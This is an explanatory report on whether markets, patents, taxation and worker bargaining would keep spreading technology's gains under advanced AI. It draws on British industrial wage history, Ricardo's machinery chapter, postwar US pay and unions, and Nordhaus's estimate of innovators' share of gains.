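# Whether the institutions that spread the gains from technology will keep working under advanced AI

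## Five ways technology's gains have reached most people

Most people in industrial countries live far better than their ancestors did two centuries ago, and new technology is a large part of the reason. Steam power, electricity and computers made some owners very rich, but most other people gained too. Wages rose, goods became cheaper, know-how spread, governments taxed the new income and built schools with it, and workers used votes and unions to claim a larger share. These gains spread slowly. By many estimates, British wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with the productivity of the Industrial Revolution, as Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) note in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, a study of how machinery affected early textile workers.

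Each of the five channels ran through institutions such as markets, patent law, tax offices, parliaments and unions, and each depended on conditions that could change, for instance that employers have to hire people to produce more. Whether the channels would still spread the gains from advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well and as cheaply as people, depends on which of those conditions would survive. Economists, historians and AI researchers disagree about that, partly because they disagree about why the gains spread in the first place.

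### One loom, five channels

Suppose an inventor builds a loom that halves the cost of cloth, not counting the yarn. On the old loom, a yard costs 10 pence, of which 8 go to the weaver and 2 pay for the loom and workshop. On the new loom, a yard costs 5 pence, of which 3 go to the weaver and 2 pay for the loom and workshop.

Economists call the loom and the workshop capital, which means everything productive other than labour, such as machines, buildings, software and data centres. The labour share is the part of income that goes to people for their work, and the capital share is the rest, which goes to owners. After a café pays for beans, milk and electricity, for example, what is left of its takings goes either to the staff or to whoever owns the espresso machine, the premises and the business. In the weaving example, the labour share dropped from 80% to 60%. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit,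 Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts the US labour share at around 60% for over a century. But the share has fallen in many countries, as Loungani notes in an International Monetary Fund review of Acemoglu and Johnson's book *Power and Progress*.

The effect on weavers depends first on how much more cloth people buy. At unchanged hourly pay, weavers now earn 3 pence per yard instead of 8, so sales have to grow to about 2.7 times their old level to require as many weaving hours as before. That is plausible while most people own one shirt, but much less so once they have plenty of clothes. Work can also appear in neighbouring trades. When factory spinning made yarn cheap in the 1780s, demand for hand-loom weavers soared, as Allen (2016) recounts in *The Hand Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*. Later the power loom took over weaving too, and hand-loom weavers sank into poverty. A new machine can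 also create new tasks, such as maintaining it. Acemoglu and Johnson regard new tasks as the more powerful remedy because they make workers more valuable instead of only moving them to other work.

All three possibilities depend on firms needing workers. Somewhere in the economy, there must be work that a machine cannot do more cheaply and in which one more person adds enough to be worth hiring.

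Wages follow what one additional worker would add to output, which economists call marginal productivity. This can differ from average output per worker. If ten people in a mill watch automatic looms that produce 1,000 yards of cloth a day, the average is 100 yards per worker. But an eleventh watcher might add nothing, so the owner won't compete to hire one. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that economists generally assume average and marginal productivity rise together, though theory does not guarantee it. They add that automation widens the gap between the two.

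A related distinction is between machines that make workers scarce and machines that replace them. A courier firm with thirty vans and ten drivers has a strong reason to compete for drivers, and if it adds more vans, the drivers' share of the firm's income grows. A supermarket that installs more self-service tills needs fewer cashiers, and the cashiers' share shrinks. Labour and capital are complements (economists say "gross complements") if more capital raises labour's share of income, and substitutes ("gross substitutes") if more capital lowers that share.

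The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. Two inputs are called complements if it is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. If machinery per worker rises by 10% and the elasticity is 0.5, wages rise by roughly 20% relative to the return on a machine. That more than offsets the increase in machines, so labour's share of income rises. If the elasticity is 2, wages rise by only about 5% relative to that return, and labour's share falls. Wages can still rise when labour's share falls, because a smaller share of a larger income can be a larger amount.

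Buyers gain little at first, because the inventor holds a patent and has no reason to pass the saving on. A yard of cloth sells for just under the old price of 10 pence and costs 5 pence to make, so the inventor keeps nearly 5 pence. This is rent, which is income beyond what it takes to keep a firm or a resource in its present use. The only drinks kiosk inside a stadium earns rent on a bottle of water, since it would stay open even if it charged much less. Once the patent runs out or somebody designs around it, rival mills undercut one another until the price is close to 5 pence.

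Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they did pay. Before the rivals came, a yard of cloth sold for 10 pence, so a buyer who valued it at 12 pence had a surplus of 2 pence. Afterwards the price was 5 pence. That buyer's surplus rose to 7 pence, and someone who valued the cloth at 7 pence, and so used to go without, now had a surplus of 2 pence. Nearly all of the inventor's rent became consumer surplus, and the new buyers gained some extra surplus.

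This works only if rivals can enter the market. Patents, secrets, control of a vital input, or the cost of building a mill can keep them out. In early cotton spinning, Acemoglu and Johnson write, the large profits went to those who could capture market share and defend their patents. Richard Arkwright became enormously rich, while Samuel Crompton, whose spinning mule was at least as important, died poor. Buyers also need money. Cheap cloth does little for a weaver with no income, so the price channel depends on the wage channel or on something that replaces it.

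People can buy cheap cloth without understanding the loom that made it. If the loom's design also spreads, people elsewhere can build their own looms, adapt them to wool or linen, and improve them. But drawings give them only part of the knowledge they need. An American cotton weaver in 1902 made over 25 times as much cloth per hour as one in 1802, and tended seven or eight power looms instead of a single handloom. In *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?*, Bessen (2012) finds that changes in the relative prices of labour and capital explain little of this growth in output per hour, and attributes much of the saving in labour to knowledge and skills that the weavers acquired.

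So the knowledge channel requires that people can get the design and have the means to use it, including the skill and the money to buy the machine. In 1780, British cotton spinners complained to Parliament that jennies, spinning machines small enough for a cottage, were "in the Hands of the Poor", while the patented factory machines generally belonged to the rich.

Governments can also spread the gains by taxing the inventor's profit, the weavers' wages or the cloth, and spending the money on schools and clean water for people who have nothing to do with weaving. This works only if the gain appears where the government can tax it, and if whoever controls the budget wants to spend the money on the general public or can't refuse to. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states needed an educated workforce to compete and willing soldiers to fight, and that these needs pushed them towards public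 schooling and wider political rights.

The last channel is voice, meaning the use of votes and unions to change how the gains are divided. While the inventor is still earning 5 pence of rent a yard, a union might win 2 of them for the weavers if they can stop the looms by walking out. Voters might get a minimum wage or a shorter patent if elections bind the people in power. Workers therefore need either labor they can usefully withhold or a political right that doesn't depend on it. Technology can also shift bargaining power without replacing anyone. Acemoglu and Johnson mention machinery that makes workers easier to monitor, which can strengthen the firm's position.

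These channels sometimes conflict. When competition lowers prices, the money buyers save can't also go to workers through union wages or to the government through taxes. A government that protects a mill from competitors in order to tax it raises revenue but keeps shirts expensive. More often, the channels support one another. Schools train the people who can copy the loom, and workers use their wages to buy cloth and pay taxes.

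### Two explanations for the same record

Acemoglu and Johnson use the term "productivity bandwagon" for the belief that higher productivity raises wages by itself. Markus' Academy's *Power and Progress*, notes on a 2023 lecture by Acemoglu, presents the usual economist's view that when workers become more productive, firms want more of them, and competition to hire them raises pay. A stricter version of the argument assumes that doubling every input doubles output, and that firms can always obtain more machines at the same cost. Owners of machines then can't keep the gain from a better technology, because anyone can add machines on the same terms. Competition passes the gain to labour, the input that is hard to multiply. Acemoglu and Johnson accept this argument where its assumptions apply, and the long rise in living standards is consistent with it.

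MIT Sloan's *What is a productivity bandwagon?* defines the productivity bandwagon as the outcome itself, in which technology helps workers and prosperity spreads. From here on, this report uses the term to mean the belief that technology brings that outcome, because the belief is what people dispute.

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that shared prosperity requires both technology that makes an additional worker more valuable and institutions that let workers claim part of the gains. They base this largely on Britain's hand-loom weavers, whose real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. In their view, societies can choose both the direction of technology and the balance of power, so a society could get either one right or wrong with AI.

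Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people tolerably well for two reasons. The first is that people influence them explicitly, by voting, choosing what to buy and going on strike. The second, which Kulveit and colleagues suspect matters more, is implicit in these systems' need for human labour and thought. Because of that need, those in charge have to keep people fed, trained and reasonably cooperative. If AI could do the work, this implicit influence would weaken, and in the researchers' view voting and consumer choice would weaken with it. Their argument therefore covers taxes, schools and elections as well as wages.

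They add that the implicit support is hard to notice because nobody has seen a society without it, which is fair but also makes the claim hard to test. The countries that shared technology's gains widely also needed their people's work, with oil states as a partial exception, so it is hard to tell from history how much good laws achieved and how much was due to that need. David Ricardo, who believed in the bandwagon early on but changed his mind, considered the extreme case in an 1821 letter. He wrote that if machinery could do everything that labour does, "there would be no demand for labor."

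### What AI can do in late 2026

Ricardo's limiting case is close to what economists call full automation, in which machines can do every task needed for production, so human labour no longer limits output. Advanced AI requires less than this, since it concerns cognitive work and doesn't require robots that can do physical work such as laying bricks.

Current systems fall short of both, though by less than a year ago. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published the latest measurements from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Models do worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests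 of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on the office work of the research group Epoch AI and found that the leading ones met 65% of the requirements Epoch would set an employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that the newest models still missed that standard. Epoch's test no longer includes drawing basic charts. Fable 5.2's predecessor, Fable 5.1, usually draws an acceptable one at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Anthropic's Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but notes that most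 jobs involve more than a computer.

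## The historical record: Britain from 1760 and the United States from 1945

Britain mechanised first, so it has the longest record of how a new technology's gains reach wage earners. In 1845 Friedrich Engels published a book on the English working class, accusing industrialists of growing rich on workers' misery. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) named the years from 1780 to 1840 after him. Output per British worker rose by 46% in that period, but the average real wage, which is pay adjusted for the cost of living, rose by only 12%. Wage earners did worst from 1800 to 1830, when output per worker grew by 0.63% a year and real wages did not grow. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

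Owners of capital collected most of the difference. In Allen's figures, the yearly return on capital rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% in the mid-nineteenth, and profits rose from about 20% of national income to over 40%.

### How firm the numbers are

Nobody in 1800 measured national income or total profits, so Allen had to reconstruct them. For output, Allen used other historians' estimates for five years between 1760 and 1860 and filled in the years between. For wages, Allen raised Charles Feinstein's index of manual workers' earnings by 14% to allow for better-paid salaried and self-employed people. Allen then multiplied that wage by the number of workers to get total wages, multiplied rent per acre by the area of farmland to get total rent, and counted the rest of output as profit. Any error in wages therefore causes an equal and opposite error in profits.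 If output is 100 and rent is 15, for example, estimating wages at 50 when they were really 55 puts profit at 35 instead of 30.

Historians mostly agree on how much money people earned but disagree about prices, especially the price of bread, since bread and flour took nearly 30% of a working family's budget. Gregory Clark, the leading optimist, estimated the price of bread from the price of wheat, suspecting that bakers had lowered the quality of their loaves. Allen used the recorded prices of a standard loaf whose quality the law defined. Acemoglu and Johnson side with Allen, because Clark offers no direct evidence that bread got worse.

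Most income series start from day wages, but nobody knows how many days a year labourers worked. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages?*, instead used payments to workers hired by the year and found that the older estimates understate incomes during the Industrial Revolution.

The output figure has also come down. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, recalculated it using Allen's method and got 39% instead of 46%. Newer estimates of national income give 38%.

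| Real wage series | Growth from 1780 to 1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein, as Allen reports it | 12% |
| Feinstein's money wages with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

Output grew by 38%. Real wages grew far less than that in the first two series, about as much in the third, and more in Clark's. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the two higher series. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that even in Clark's series real wages barely rose until well into the 1810s, compared with the middle or late 1820s in Feinstein's and Allen's. Most historians accept that wages grew steadily from the later 1830s.

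Crafts also disputes that labour's share of income fell. Between 1800 and 1830, pay rose by only 0.15% a year relative to the prices of what workers bought, but by 0.59% a year relative to the prices of what Britain produced. The two rates differ because goods such as cloth were getting cheaper much faster than goods such as bread. The second measure is the right one for calculating labour's share, and with it Crafts finds that the share rose from 55.8% in 1800 to 59.2% in 1840, whereas Allen has it falling to 49%. In Crafts's account, profits still took a growing share, but at the expense of landowners' rents.

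But the first measure matters to a family that lives on bread, and by that measure there was still a pause, though a milder one. Falling prices did little for British workers at first because the new machines mainly made clothing cheaper, and clothing took only about 8% of a working family's budget. Food took nearly three quarters, and no machine had cut the cost of wheat as the spinning mule had cut the cost of yarn. Tariffs on imported grain, known as the Corn Laws, also helped to keep food expensive until Parliament repealed them in 1846.

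There was also little new income to share. By Crafts's figures, output per worker was only 16% higher in 1820 than in 1770, and real pay was 12% higher. Steam power added about 0.02% a year to productivity growth before 1830, because early engines burned so much coal that few firms wanted one. Meanwhile, the population was growing about three times as fast as before 1770. Crafts estimates that this would have cut real wages by about a quarter in earlier centuries. Crafts concludes that the Industrial Revolution is a poor precedent for a technology that quickly raises productivity at workers' expense. That seems right. A faster technology would create more income to share, but it would also give people less time to change trades.

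### The hand-loom weavers

National averages don't show what happened to the weavers. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795 it took 300. People still had to weave the yarn by hand, and the number of hand-loom weavers grew from 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806. A weaver then earned about 240 pence a week, twice as much as a cotton factory worker. Weekly pay fell to 99 pence by 1820 and to 75 by 1830. A parliamentary committee, averaging over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat, calculated that a weaver's weekly income bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds twenty years later.

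Hand-loom weavers' pay had more than halved before machines took much of their work. Acemoglu and Johnson blame the power loom, but their employment figures fit that explanation badly for the years before 1820. In 1820 factories employed only 11,000 weavers, while the number of hand-loom weavers had risen to 240,000. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so newcomers kept arriving, and this crowding probably caused a good part of the early fall in pay.

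The power loom completed the decline of hand weaving. Britain had about 14,000 power looms in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833. By the mid-1820s, one boy minding two of them could make up to fifteen times as much cloth as a weaver at home. Over 200,000 people were still weaving by hand in 1833. Some hated the idea of factory discipline, but there was also little other work for them. Cotton factories were not growing fast enough to take them in, Lancashire had no other booming industry, and mill owners preferred women and children, who cost less and were easier to control. By 1850 about 40,000 hand-loom weavers remained.

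The weavers asked Parliament for a minimum wage, and Parliament turned them down in 1808. Fewer than one man in ten could vote, and until 1824 the law banned workers from bargaining together. But factory owners had an understanding not to hire one another's workers, and nobody prosecuted them. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand political reform, and the authorities broke up the meeting by force in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

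A minimum wage might not have saved the trade. Allen argues that weavers' high earnings in the 1790s made the power loom worth developing, because the labour it saved was so expensive that even a fairly inefficient machine could pay for itself. If the weavers had won higher pay, the power loom might have arrived sooner.

### Ricardo's second thoughts

David Ricardo entered Parliament in 1819 and told the House of Commons the same year that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to the third edition of his main work saying he had been wrong. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably changed his mind, though nobody has found a particular moment when it did.

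In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, Ricardo gives the example of an owner with £20,000 of capital. Of this, £7,000 is buildings and tools, and £13,000 is food and other necessaries, which the owner pays out as wages. Each year the workers produce £15,000 worth of necessaries. The owner consumes £2,000 of that as profit and has £13,000 left for next year's wages.

One year, the owner has half the workers build a machine. The other half keep producing necessities, but only £7,500 worth. The owner takes the usual £2,000, which leaves £5,500 for wages.

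| | Ordinary year | Year of building the machine | Following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages the owner pays | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Output of necessaries | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Owner's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

The owner is as rich as before, with £7,000 in buildings and tools, a machine worth £7,500 and £5,500 in necessities, but can now employ less than half as many people at the old wage. Ricardo says he had wrongly assumed that whatever raises owners' income must also raise the total that workers live on.

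Ricardo's example depends on taking people away from producing what workers consume. Nassau Senior built on this point in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), where he argued that machinery can lower the general level of wages in only two cases. In the first, which is Ricardo's, the people who build the machine would otherwise have produced goods for workers. In the second, the machine uses up goods that workers would have consumed, and uses up more of them than it makes. Ricardo had an example of the second case too, a farmer who finds it better to give the food of fifty labourers to horses.

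Ricardo did not want to discourage machinery. He thought inventions arrive gradually and owners mostly pay for them out of new savings rather than money already going to wages. Machines also make goods cheaper, so owners can save more out of the same profit, and in time those savings employ more people. The harm he described in the chapter comes from a shortage of capital, which saving can cure. His 1821 remark about machinery that does all the work describes a different problem, which no amount of saving would solve.

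### What ended the pause

Allen's explanation for the end of the pause resembles Ricardo's remedy. Better techniques let each worker produce more, but only with more equipment, housing and roads. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at about 0.2 in 1810, so low that extra workers could hardly make up for missing capital. When technology improved faster after 1800, capital became scarce and its owners collected the gain. Workers on average saved nothing and capitalists saved about a fifth of their income, so investment rose with profits, from about 6% of national income in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s. By mid-century there was enough capital to match the new techniques, and wages began to rise with output.

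Allen turned this account into a small mathematical model and fitted it to the division of income in just two years, 1770 and 1860. The model reproduced the timing of the turn in wages between those dates, although Allen had not built that timing into it. In a version with no population growth, the pause in wages disappeared, because the economy no longer had to equip so many extra workers. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising, so population growth cannot be the whole explanation.

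The model has no unions or elections. Its success shows that wages could have recovered without these institutions, but not that the institutions made no difference. And if Crafts is right that labour's share of income hardly fell, the model explains a bigger shift than actually happened.

New kinds of work also helped. Acemoglu and Johnson date these from the railways of the 1830s, and say they became widespread only after about 1850, when manufacturers were hiring people for design, repair, maintenance and clerical work. Crafts dates them earlier. The share of families in lower-middle-class occupations rose from 8.6% in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846. The effect of new work is hard to separate from Allen's explanation, since a new railway is both a large investment and a source of new kinds of jobs.

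Most of the political reforms came too late to have started the rise in wages. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote mainly to middle-class men. Many working men in towns got it in 1867, and many in the countryside in 1884. Unions became legal in 1824 but had no secure legal status until the 1870s. In 1892 they had only about 1.6 million members, roughly a tenth of the workforce. Parliament set up a national system of elementary schools in 1870 and made attendance compulsory in 1880. Allen finds little increase in schooling or literacy during the Industrial Revolution.

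The Factory Acts fit the dates better. The Act of 1833 banned children under nine from most textile mills and appointed inspectors, and the Act of 1847 limited women and young people to ten hours of work a day. These laws may have raised adult wages a little by making labour scarcer, but they covered few industries and did not set wages.

Politics more plausibly explains the wage gains that followed. From 1860 to 1900, real wages grew by 1.61% a year and output per worker by only 1.03%, so workers regained part of their lost share of income as voting rights, unions and schools spread. Cheap American grain and emigration also helped raise real wages, though Allen considers both secondary.

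Wage data also omit much of what made industrial towns grim. Acemoglu and Johnson cite parts of Manchester where 7,095 people shared 33 privies. Living conditions in cities may have kept getting worse until the 1850s, well after wages had begun to rise. Building sewers took public money and legal powers, so higher pay was not enough. In Britain, then, investment and the demand for labour were probably the main reasons wages began to rise, while shorter hours, schools and clean water depended on government.

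### American pay since 1947

For about 25 years after the Second World War, pay in the United States rose almost as fast as productivity, much as believers in the productivity bandwagon expect. Bivens and Mishel (2015), of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with union links, calculated that productivity rose by 97% between 1948 and 1973, and the hourly pay of ordinary private-sector workers by 91%. Between 1973 and 2014, they calculated, productivity rose by another 72%, but hourly pay by only 9%.

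Part of that gap comes from the choice of price index, as in Britain, because the prices of what Americans buy have risen faster than the prices of what they produce. Another part comes from leaving out managers and other high earners, whose pay rose much faster. Stansbury and Summers (2018) found in *Productivity and Pay* that since 1973 an extra percentage point of productivity growth has gone with an extra 0.7 to 1 point of growth in median and average pay. So productivity growth still seems to raise pay, while something else has been holding typical pay down.

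Weaker unions are one possible explanation for rising inequality. About a third of American employees belonged to a union in the mid-1950s, and only about a tenth do now. Inequality was low when unions were strong and has risen as they shrank, but this does not by itself show that unions kept inequality down. High demand for ordinary workers after the war may have both raised their pay and strengthened their unions. There is also little data from before 1973 on which individuals were union members.

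*Unions and Inequality Over the Twentieth Century* (Farber, Herbst and colleagues, 2021) fills that gap with old opinion surveys of about 980,000 people, mostly by Gallup, which had asked about union membership since 1936. Union households earned roughly 10 to 22% more than similar households. This premium stayed fairly steady for decades, but the membership changed greatly. When unions were at their largest, their members had much less education than other people and were less likely to be white. The premium therefore went largely to people who would otherwise have been near the bottom of the income distribution.

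To test whether unions reduced inequality, Farber and colleagues studied two occasions when the federal government strengthened them. A 1935 law protected the right to organise, and during the Second World War the National War Labor Board made it easier for unions to keep members. Local trends in pay did not cause either of these gains in union strength. The researchers conclude that unions explain a significant share of the large fall in inequality between the mid-1930s and the late 1940s.

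This is the best evidence that bargaining changed who got the gains, rather than just accompanying growth that would have spread them anyway. However, wartime wage controls and very high taxes on top incomes were also reducing inequality in the same years. The method measures the effect of unions' growth, and their later decline may not have had the opposite effect. Lower inequality also does not mean that every worker gained, since some of the union premium may have come out of the pay of non-union workers.

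### New jobs and lost ones

Technology also kept creating work. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) assembled eight decades of new job titles and linked them to American census records and patents. In an earlier draft, Autor, Salomons and Seegmiller (2021) estimated that most people now work in kinds of jobs that have appeared since 1940. A forecast made in 1940 that counted only the jobs machines would destroy would have badly underestimated later employment.

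The new jobs changed around 1980, however. Before then, they were mostly production and office jobs with middling pay. Since then, they have mostly been well-paid professional jobs and, to a lesser extent, badly paid service jobs. A factory worker who lost a job in 1955 had a fair chance of finding new work at similar pay without going back to school, but by 1995 much more of the new work required a degree or paid less.

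The clearest recent failure to adjust came from trade. Chinese exports to the United States surged in the 1990s and again after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. For an American furniture worker, a cheap import has much the same effect as a machine that makes furniture. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared places whose industries faced heavy Chinese competition with places that faced little. Many workers did not move to other industries or other towns, although standard theory suggested they would. Employment and wages fell in the exposed places, and government benefits replaced only a small part of the lost income. A 2016 study by Autor, Dorn, Hanson, Acemoglu and Brendan Price estimated the total loss at 2 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011. The damage to the worst-hit places was still visible in 2019, almost a decade after the growth in imports had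 levelled off.

Meanwhile, most Americans gained from lower prices for furniture, toys and clothes, while the losses fell on a few hundred towns. The country was a rich democracy that knew where those towns were and had a programme for retraining people who lost their jobs to trade. The shock was also small by the standards of advanced AI, and the economy was still creating jobs in other places and industries. Even so, many of the people who needed those jobs never got them.

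### Markets or politics

Acemoglu and Johnson interpret this record as a history of political struggle. Early British industrialists chose machines that replaced skilled workers and kept most of the profit because workers had neither votes nor unions. After about 1850, newer technologies gave workers more to do, and workers gained the power to claim a share of the profit. The United States had both this kind of technology and this kind of worker power after the war, but has had less of each since about 1980. Acemoglu and Johnson add that owners could have run factories with shorter hours and safer conditions using the same machines.

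Critics such as the economist Joshua Gans give markets more of the credit. They argue that firms competing for scarce workers have to raise pay even if no one forces them to, and that political change mostly follows economic change. The British dates support the critics on wages, which began to rise decades before most working men could vote. Farber and colleagues' results support Acemoglu and Johnson on how the gains were divided, as do international comparisons. Computers spread through both France and the United States after 1980, but inequality rose much less in France.

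The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a strike works only when the employer cannot easily replace the strikers. American unions made great advances during a war in which the government badly needed steel, coal and ships. The hand-loom weavers had grievances at least as strong, but employers could always find more weavers, and later they could use power looms instead.

For the same reason, we cannot tell from history what would happen under advanced AI. In all of these cases, production still needed a great deal of human work. Allen's explanation of the British recovery depends on extra capital being of little use without people to work with it. If machines could work without people, more investment would not necessarily raise wages. The jobs that have appeared since 1940 went to people because nothing else could do them as cheaply. Ricardo relied on the same condition when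 he argued against discouraging machinery. He wrote that capital that stayed in the country would always employ somebody, because "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men".

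## Studies of competition and patents: how much innovators kept

Cloth became much cheaper during the decades when British wages barely rose. Buyers gain more from a cheaper way of making something when the innovator keeps less of the saving, or keeps it for less time.

Economists usually find that innovators keep very little of the gains from their innovations. The standard figure comes from William Nordhaus (2004). *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* estimated that American innovators kept 2.2% of the gains from innovation between 1948 and 2001. The model behind this estimate is more useful for thinking about AI than the figure itself, which covers one country in one period, because the model shows what would have to change for innovators to keep more.

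### How the model works

Suppose again that a new loom cuts the cost of a yard of cloth from 10 pence to 5. In the model, the innovator at first keeps a fraction *a* of the saving. If *a* is 0.2, that is 1 penny of the 5, and cloth sells for 6 pence. That share then shrinks at a rate *d* each year, as patents expire, rivals copy the loom or design around it, or someone invents a better one. If *d* is 0.08, the innovator keeps about 0.92 pence a yard after one year and 0.45 pence after ten.

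Most industries keep improving, so at any time firms are profiting from many past innovations at once. If productivity grows at a steady rate *h*, the extra profit settles at this share of costs:

margin = *a* × *h* / (*d* − *h*)

Nordhaus gives an example in which *a* is 0.2, *d* is 0.08 and *h* is 0.018. This year's innovations cut costs by 1.8%, and innovators keep a fifth of that, or 0.36% of costs. They also still earn income from each earlier innovation, which shrinks by 8% a year. Because costs fall by 1.8% a year, that income shrinks by only 6.2% a year relative to costs. Adding the income from this year's innovations and all earlier ones gives innovators 0.36% divided by 0.062, or 5.8% of costs.

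If productivity grew by 5% a year and nothing else changed, innovators' first-year profit would rise to 1% of costs, and income from older innovations would shrink by only 3% a year relative to costs, so the margin would be 33%. At 7% growth it would be 140%. If *h* reached *d*, income from old innovations would stop shrinking relative to costs, so the sum would have no limit and the formula would no longer work. A real industry would probably not reach that point with *a* and *d* unchanged, because such a margin would attract every rival able to copy the product.

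| Case | *a* | *d* | *h* | Margin over cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's example | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.018 | 5.8% |
| Faster innovation | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 33% |
| Imitation half as fast | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.018 | 16% |
| Innovation and imitation both twice as fast | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.036 | 5.8% |

AI could speed up innovation by doing research. It could slow imitation if the best systems need data centres that few firms can afford, or speed it up if rivals can use AI to copy a product or find a way around a patent. Margins rise only if AI speeds up innovation more than imitation. If both become twice as fast, margins stay the same.

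Buyers can be better off even when margins are higher. Once the margin has settled, prices fall as fast as costs do, so buyers in the faster economy see prices drop by 5% a year instead of 1.8%. Faster innovation doesn't change how innovators and buyers divide each saving. Firms earn more only because profits from more innovations overlap. Slower imitation hurts buyers because each saving takes longer to reach them. In this model, then, buyers should worry more about AI making products hard to copy than about faster innovation.

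### From the model to 2.2%

To estimate *a*, Nordhaus used official figures for the American economy outside farming. If innovators keep much of the value they create, profits should rise noticeably relative to costs when productivity grows quickly, but they rose only a little. Nordhaus ran the calculation in eight ways, some with yearly figures and some with ten-year averages, and got values of *a* from about 6% to 10%, with a central estimate of 7%. Nordhaus could not estimate *d* from the same data, so set it at 20% a year, which fits the evidence on how long owners keep renewing their patents.

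With those numbers, an innovator keeps 7% of a saving at first, 2.6% after five years and less than 1% after ten, while everyone else continues to benefit. Nordhaus added up both streams of gains over all future years, assuming 3% annual economic growth and discounting future profits by 10% a year. Innovators' share came to 2.2% of the total, and the other versions of the estimate ranged from 1.3% to 3.3%.

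The value of technology stocks rose by nearly $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000. Nordhaus calculated that the firms would have had to keep at least half of the gains they created to justify that rise. If they kept 7% at first, as innovators generally did, the extra profits were worth only about $410 billion. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), Nordhaus added estimates for major industries and reached the same conclusion.

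There are several reasons to be careful with the 2.2%. Nordhaus worked with national totals, and his method detects only profits that rise and fall with productivity growth, so a monopoly that earns the same large profit every year becomes part of the baseline. Booms also raise profits and measured productivity together, even without any invention, which could make *a* look too high. When Nordhaus tried to trace how profits from innovation faded over time, the results made no sense, and he blamed the business cycle. Foreign inventions also make the estimate less reliable, since they raise American productivity while much of the profit goes abroad.

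The erosion rate, *d*, is an assumption, and the estimate of *a* depends heavily on it. In some versions, *a* is as low as 1.5% when *d* is 10%, and it can be as high as 21% when *d* is 40%. The innovator's share of total gains varies less, because a larger initial share erodes faster.

The definition of profit matters most in interpreting the 2.2% figure, because Nordhaus counted only profit above the normal return on an investment of similar risk. By this definition, a company that spends $1 billion on research and earns back that billion plus an ordinary return has kept nothing, although its customers paid for all of the research. The 2.2% therefore excludes the income innovators needed to make the research worthwhile, and their total income from innovation was larger.

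The other 97.8% went to everyone else, rich and poor, but the estimate does not show how much went to each. The data end in 2001, before Facebook was founded.

A study of a single group of products avoids some of these problems. In *Who Benefits from New Medical Technologies?*, Philipson and Jena (2005) studied the HIV drugs introduced in the United States from the late 1980s. They estimated how many years of life the drugs added for each year's newly infected patients and valued those years in dollars. After subtracting what was paid for the drugs, they found that patients gained about $1.33 trillion. They projected total sales of $74 billion for the companies and subtracted 15% for production costs, which left $63 billion. That is about 5% of the combined gain, even though they did not subtract the cost of research. The result depends on the value placed on a year of life, but halving that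 value would raise the companies' share to only about 9%.

Neither estimate explains what makes an innovator's advantage fade. Better evidence on that comes from cases in which governments opened up patents early.

### Bell's patents

In 1949 the US government sued AT&T, whose Bell System ran most of the country's telephones, for monopolising telephone equipment. The government wanted to separate Bell from Western Electric, its manufacturing arm. The Department of Defense, which relied on Bell's research, lobbied against this, and the case ended in 1956 with a milder settlement. Bell had to license its existing patents free of charge and stay out of other industries. The free licences covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all American patents then in force.

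Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, counted how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. They compared 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others from the same years and technical fields that had been cited equally often before 1949. Citations to the two groups followed similar trends until 1954. From 1955, when the outline of the settlement was already becoming known, other companies cited Bell's patents 17% more than the comparison would predict. Young, small firms and individual inventors increased their citations by 32%, and everyone else by 6%.

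Four large companies, including General Electric, already had access to Bell's patents, and they did not start citing them more. The free licences therefore probably caused the increase in citations, rather than a sudden interest in the technology. Between 1955 and 1960, other companies also applied for about 25% more patents than they otherwise would have in fields where Bell had to license a patent for free.

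About 42% of Bell's patents were for telecommunications, but almost none of the extra citations came from that industry. Watzinger and colleagues reported the same contrast when they published the study in 2020. Bell's telephone companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so rivals could now use the inventions but had nobody to sell to. The government had to sue again in 1974, and that case ended in the break-up of Bell.

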